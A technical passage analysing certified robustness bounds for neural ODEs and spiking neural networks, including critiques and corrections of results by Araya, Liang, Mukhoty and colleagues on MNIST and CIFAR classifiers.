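By time 5, the flow has removed more than 99% of any perturbation, but the network tolerates exactly the same attack as it would without the flow. Larger weights in the final layer don't help either, because they scale both sides of the margin rule equally.

A flow can also widen the gap between class scores and still weaken the certificate. In the earlier example $dh/dt = h - h^3$, positive states move to 1 and negative ones to $-1$. Suppose the two classes have scores $h$ and $-h$. A state that starts at 0.8 keeps its class under any perturbation smaller than 0.8, however long the flow runs. But the flow expands distances near zero, so $\mu = 1$ for the system as a whole, and the certified radius falls from 0.8 without the flow to 0.35 at time 1 and 0.0067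 at time 5.

A growth rate that covers only the relevant states gives a better bound. Trajectories that start between 0.58 and 1.02 never leave that interval, and distances between them never grow, so a perturbation of up to 0.22 cannot change the predicted class, however long the network runs. This bound is still well below the true limit of 0.8.

### Counting output spikes

When the class with the most output spikes wins, adding a spike to a rival or removing one from the winner reduces the winner's lead over that rival by one. If the winner has six spikes and its closest rival has three, any two such changes leave the winner unchanged, but three can produce a tie.

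The table shows several changes to such an output over 12 time steps. In the clean run, the winner fires at every odd step and the runner-up at steps 2, 6 and 10.

| Change | Entries that differ | Votes afterwards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner loses one spike, runner-up gains one | 2 | 5 and 4 | Unchanged |
| Winner loses two, runner-up gains one | 3 | 4 and 4 | Tie |
| Winner loses two, runner-up gains two | 4 | 4 and 5 | Changed |
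| Every spike arrives one step late | 18 | 6 and 3 | Unchanged |

The delayed spike trains differ from the original at 18 of 24 entries and still give the same class, but four well-chosen changes reverse the decision. A small distance between spike trains guarantees the same class if the lead is large enough, though the class can also stay the same when the distance is large.

If a bound limits the change in each output neuron's spike count to $B$, the predicted class can lose $B$ spikes while the runner-up gains $B$, so the prediction is guaranteed only if the lead exceeds $2B$. A lead of three spikes is enough for $B = 1$ but not for $B = 2$. In the small three-layer example based on Moser and Lunglmayr's network, the output count could change by 3 even under a negligible perturbation. A classifier whose output neurons all had that bound would need a lead of seven spikes, and a neuron that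 runs for eight steps can send at most eight.

Some networks instead let the output neurons accumulate potential without firing or leaking. One changed spike from hidden neuron $i$ then changes the gap between outputs $j$ and $k$ by $|w_{ji} - w_{ki}|$. If no such difference exceeds 0.2, a gap of 1.5 stays positive after seven changed spikes.

These output neurons never reset, so MPPD equals the true change in their potentials, although it generally doesn't for neurons in a spiking layer. The corrected bound on MPPD could then limit how much the scores change, but only if we can also limit how many spikes change in the last hidden layer.

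### Random networks and random flips

Araya and colleagues (ICLR 2026) state their result directly for the predicted class. They ask how likely a network with random weights is to change its prediction when some of its binary inputs flip.

In this model, each input is $-1$ or $1$, and a neuron sends $1$ when it fires and $-1$ when it doesn't, so a silent neuron still affects the next layer. The neurons reset by subtraction and have no leak. Each hidden layer has $n$ neurons, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$, so the weighted input at each step has a standard deviation of 1. The output neuron with the most spikes determines the class.

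Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of the pixels flip and the image stays the same at every step. For one neuron, Araya and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the probability that its output at step $t$ changes by

$$C\,(1 + v_{th})\, t^2 \sqrt{\nu},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The theorem allows a number of flips of order $\sqrt n$. Taken as exactly $\sqrt n$, that is 28 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so $\nu = 1/28$. For inputs that change over time, the bound has an additional factor of $\log n$.

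The square root comes from the size of the change in potential. Each flip changes one input by 2, so flipping 28 random pixels changes the neuron's weighted input by an amount with standard deviation $2\sqrt{\nu} = 0.38$. In the first step, the output changes only if this change moves the potential across the threshold, which is likely only if the potential was close to it. With a threshold of zero, the exact probability that the output changes is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\nu}$, or 12%.

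Later steps are harder because the reset depends on earlier spikes. After $t$ steps, the neuron has received $t$ times its weighted input, and resets have subtracted one threshold for each spike so far. If the neuron has spiked the same number of times in both runs, its total input must reach the same level in each run to trigger the next spike, so the argument for the first step applies again.

The published proof of this part has a gap. It assumes a bound that grows linearly with $t$ and derives one that grows quadratically, so the induction doesn't reproduce its assumption. Applying the recursion consistently would give a factor of $2^t - 1$ instead of $t^2$.

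The theorem is still correct, because we only need to consider the first step at which the two runs disagree. Before that step, both have sent the same number of spikes, which can take at most $t$ values. The probability that the first disagreement occurs at step $t$ is therefore at most $t$ times the single-step bound. Summing over all steps up to $t$ gives a factor of $t(t+1)/2$, which is at most $t^2$. This argument also covers a disagreement at any step up to $t$, for which the paper uses a factor of $t^3$.

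### From one neuron to a network

The neurons in a layer have independent random weights. Given how many neurons in the layer below disagree at some step, each neuron in the next layer therefore disagrees independently with the same probability. Their number follows a binomial distribution, and in a wide layer it rarely goes far above its average. Araya and colleagues apply this one layer at a time. For $L$ layers, $K$ classes and $T$ steps, Theorem 2 bounds the probability that the class changes by

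$$C\,K\,T^4\,(1 + v_{th})\;\nu^{1/2^{2L+1}}\,(\log n)^{3/2} \;+\; (L-1)\,e^{-c\,\nu^{1/2^{2L-1}}\, n},$$

provided that $n$ is large enough. The second term covers the unlikely case in which far more neurons disagree than expected.

The preprint that Araya and colleagues revised on 24 November 2025 has the exponent $1/2^{2L+1}$ at the end of the proof and in the corollary for two classes. This exponent is smaller than their argument requires, which weakens the bound. In the last step, they use the limit for layer $L$, but they could use the limit for layer $L-1$ and get $1/2^{2L-1}$. They also let the exponent shrink by a factor of four in each layer to absorb constants, although the square root for a single neuron only halves it.

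The proof in Araya and colleagues' paper bounds the probability that at least one output spike changes. If none changes, the vote counts and the predicted class stay the same. A prediction can also stay the same when spike trains differ. Araya and colleagues cite this as one way their approach differs from earlier work, but their proof doesn't use it. A bound that took the winning class's lead into account could therefore be smaller.

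### The bound at the size of MNIST

For MNIST, Araya and colleagues use three layers, ten classes, 100 time steps and a threshold of 0.5. The next table gives the first term of the bound with $C = 1$ because the true constant is unknown.

| Setting | First term of the bound |
|---|---|
| 28 flipped pixels | 25 billion |
| 1 flipped pixel | 24 billion |
| 28 flipped pixels, one time step, two classes | 50 |
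| The same without the threshold and logarithmic factors | 1.95 |

A probability is never above 1, so the theorem gives no information at this size. The number of flips has little effect because the exponent for three layers is $1/128$, so $\nu^{1/128}$ is 0.974 for 28 flips and 0.949 for one. If we leave out the threshold factor and assume $\sqrt n$ flips, one time step and two classes, the first term falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{1400}$.

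A better proof could reduce that number, but not to a practical size. In a very wide network with a threshold of zero, the formula for a single neuron gives the share of neurons whose output changes in the first time step. If 3.6% of the pixels are flipped, this share is 12% in the first layer, 23% in the second and 32% in the third. For $\sqrt n$ flips to change only 1% of the third layer, $n$ would have to be about $10^{26}$.

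Araya and colleagues also interpret their result as a bias towards simple functions. Any function of inputs that are $-1$ or $1$ is a weighted sum of products of inputs. A product of many inputs is very sensitive to noise because flipping any one of them reverses its sign. If random flips rarely change a classifier's answer, most of its weight must lie on products of few inputs, a property they call spectral simplicity.

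According to their Corollary 1, a wide random network with two classes has most of its weight on products of at most about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ inputs, which is about 72 for $n = 784$. But the corollary limits the remaining weight only by the same bound as above, which is at least 1 at this size. Since the squared weights add up to 1, the corollary doesn't exclude any function when $n = 784$.

### Before and after training

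The experiments are more informative about networks of practical size. Araya and colleagues first measured how often random flips changed the output of single neurons with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. They flipped each pixel with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and averaged the results over ten sets of weights, 100 input samples and 100 perturbations of each sample. Sensitivity was low at all ten time steps. Ordinary neurons that send 0 when silent behaved much like the neurons in the theory.

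In random networks with five layers, depth increased sensitivity more than the number of time steps did, but the theorem overestimated the effect of depth.

They then trained three-layer networks with surrogate gradients on MNIST until training accuracy reached 98%. They also trained on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy reached 84.38%. For each test image, they flipped random pixels 100 times, at rates from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, and recorded how often the prediction changed. As a baseline, they did the same with ten untrained networks.

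Training made the networks less sensitive on both datasets. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, which Araya and colleagues connect with the higher training and test errors on that dataset. A trained network has learned to separate the classes, so larger gaps between vote counts could explain the lower sensitivity, but the experiment doesn't measure those gaps.

### Random flips and chosen flips

In Araya and colleagues' theorems, the clean and altered images are fixed before the weights are drawn, but an attacker sees the weights first and chooses the pixels accordingly. There are more than $10^{51}$ ways to choose 28 pixels out of 784, so adding up the failure probabilities for all of them would help only if each were below $10^{-51}$. Araya and colleagues acknowledge that this approach fails for their bound and list other kinds of perturbation as a step towards understanding adversarial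 robustness.

A random neuron's weighted input has a standard deviation of 1. Flipping 28 random pixels changes that input by about 0.38, which changes the first output of roughly one neuron in eight. An attacker who wants to lower the input can flip the 28 pixels that contribute most to it. Their contributions average about 2.2 standard deviations, so the weighted input falls by about 4.4. This almost always carries the neuron across its threshold and changes its first output.

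The experiments on trained networks also use only random flips. Liu and colleagues' spiking VGG11 withstood large random changes but failed under small adversarial ones, so low sensitivity to noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. The changes also differ in kind, since a flip replaces a pixel's value with the opposite one, whereas the usual attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ changes every pixel slightly.

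### Certifying spiking decisions directly

A certificate for a trained network has to use its actual weights. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts interval and linear bounds to LIF neurons that reset to zero. A neuron certainly fires if the lower bound on its potential reaches the threshold, and certainly doesn't if the upper bound stays below it. Otherwise, the bounds have to allow for both outcomes.

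Suppose the threshold is 1 and the potential lies between 0.8 and 1.1. The interval method gives an output between 0 and 1 and a stored potential between 0 and 1, so an uncertainty of 0.3 has grown to 1. The linear method keeps some of the connection between these quantities. In this example, it limits the spike by

$$0 \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{v - 0.8}{0.2}$$

and the stored potential by $0.8(1-s) \le u \le 1-s$. If the neuron fires, the stored potential must then be zero, which the intervals alone don't express.

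Liang and colleagues use these bounds as a training loss. Their networks run for ten time steps, but the researchers train with bounds over three steps because the bounds become too loose over longer runs. Even so, each training epoch takes 7.7 times as long as usual.

They test the result with a gradient attack on 300 images per dataset. On MNIST, the error of a convolutional network under the strongest attack falls from 50.7% to 13.0%, while its error on clean images rises from 0.3% to 4.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error under the weakest attack rises from 19.7% to 22.0%.

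These results are empirical rather than certified because the networks convert each pixel into random spikes, and new random spikes at test time can fall outside the bounds. Liang and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee the robustness" of an image for a given attack size. In a directly coded network, which has no such randomness, the same bounds would give a valid certificate if they covered all the time steps.

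An exact method describes each neuron with linear constraints and binary variables, then solves the resulting problem with an optimization solver. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) applies this method to spiking controllers, aiming to prove that the output stays within a safe range. The encoding needs binary variables for each neuron and time step, and in the worst case the solver's work grows exponentially with their number.

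Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the neurons. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) obtains this guarantee from the random input spikes. A pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 spikes with probability $x$ at each of $T$ steps, and the smoothed classifier predicts the class that is most likely over all possible spike patterns. A small change to a pixel changes the probabilities of these patterns slightly, so the class probabilities have a finite Lipschitz constant even though the neurons don't.

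The certificate then follows from a version of the margin rule. If the top class has probability $p$ and the constant is $L_T$, no attack can change the prediction if the absolute changes in all pixels add up to less than

$$\frac{p - 1/2}{L_T}.$$

Mukhoty and colleagues prove this with $L_T = T\,3^{T-1}$, which is 108 for their four time steps. They suggest that a tighter constant might exist, and $L_T = T$ is enough. If each of a pixel's $T$ spikes had its own probability, changing one probability while the others stayed fixed would change the class probability linearly, with a slope between $-1$ and $1$. Changing the pixel changes all $T$ spike probabilities together, so the total slope is between $-T$ and $T$. No smaller constant works for every network. If a network predicts a class exactly when a particular pixel spikes at least once, the probability of that class is $1 - (1-x)^T$,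 which has slope $T$ at $x = 0$.

With four steps, the correct constant is 4 instead of 108, so every certified radius in the paper can be 27 times larger. The next table gives the certified accuracy of networks trained on clean images. Its column headings are the corrected radii, which correspond to 0.0009, 0.0028 and 0.0042 in the paper. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 contains larger photographs in 100 classes.

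| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 0.025 | Certified, 0.075 | Certified, 0.1125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.22% | 72.48% | 60.29% | 37.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.27% | 41.80% | 32.02% | 18.49% |
| SVHN | 91.70% | 81.67% | 69.15% | 41.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 64.18% | 51.38% | 41.04% | 24.52% |

Mukhoty and colleagues estimate $p$ from 100 random encodings of each image and allow a 1% chance of error per certificate. At the largest radius, all 100 encodings must give the correct class. Running the network this many times uses much of the energy that spiking hardware is meant to save.

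Even the corrected radii are small. A total change of 0.1125 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 28 brightness levels, or 28 values by one level each. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 adds up to 96, more than 800 times as much. The radius can't exceed $1/(2T)$, or 0.125 for four time steps, however confident the network is.

The corrected constant also fits the measured effect of longer runs better than the published one. When Mukhoty and colleagues increased the number of steps from four to eight, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 37.37% to 32.48% for a network trained on clean images and evaluated with one encoding per image. The published constant grows by a factor of 162 over the same range, while the corrected one doubles.

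On CIFAR-10, the neural ODE classifier FI-ODE has a certified accuracy of 42.27% for attacks with an L2 norm of up to 0.141. The L2 norm of a change never exceeds the sum of its absolute values, so this certificate also covers every attack in the last column of the table. Mukhoty and colleagues' highest certified accuracy at that radius is 38.78%, with adversarial training. FI-ODE therefore certifies more images against a larger set of attacks. However, its guarantee doesn't account for the solver's error, while the smoothing certificate applies to the spiking network as it runs.
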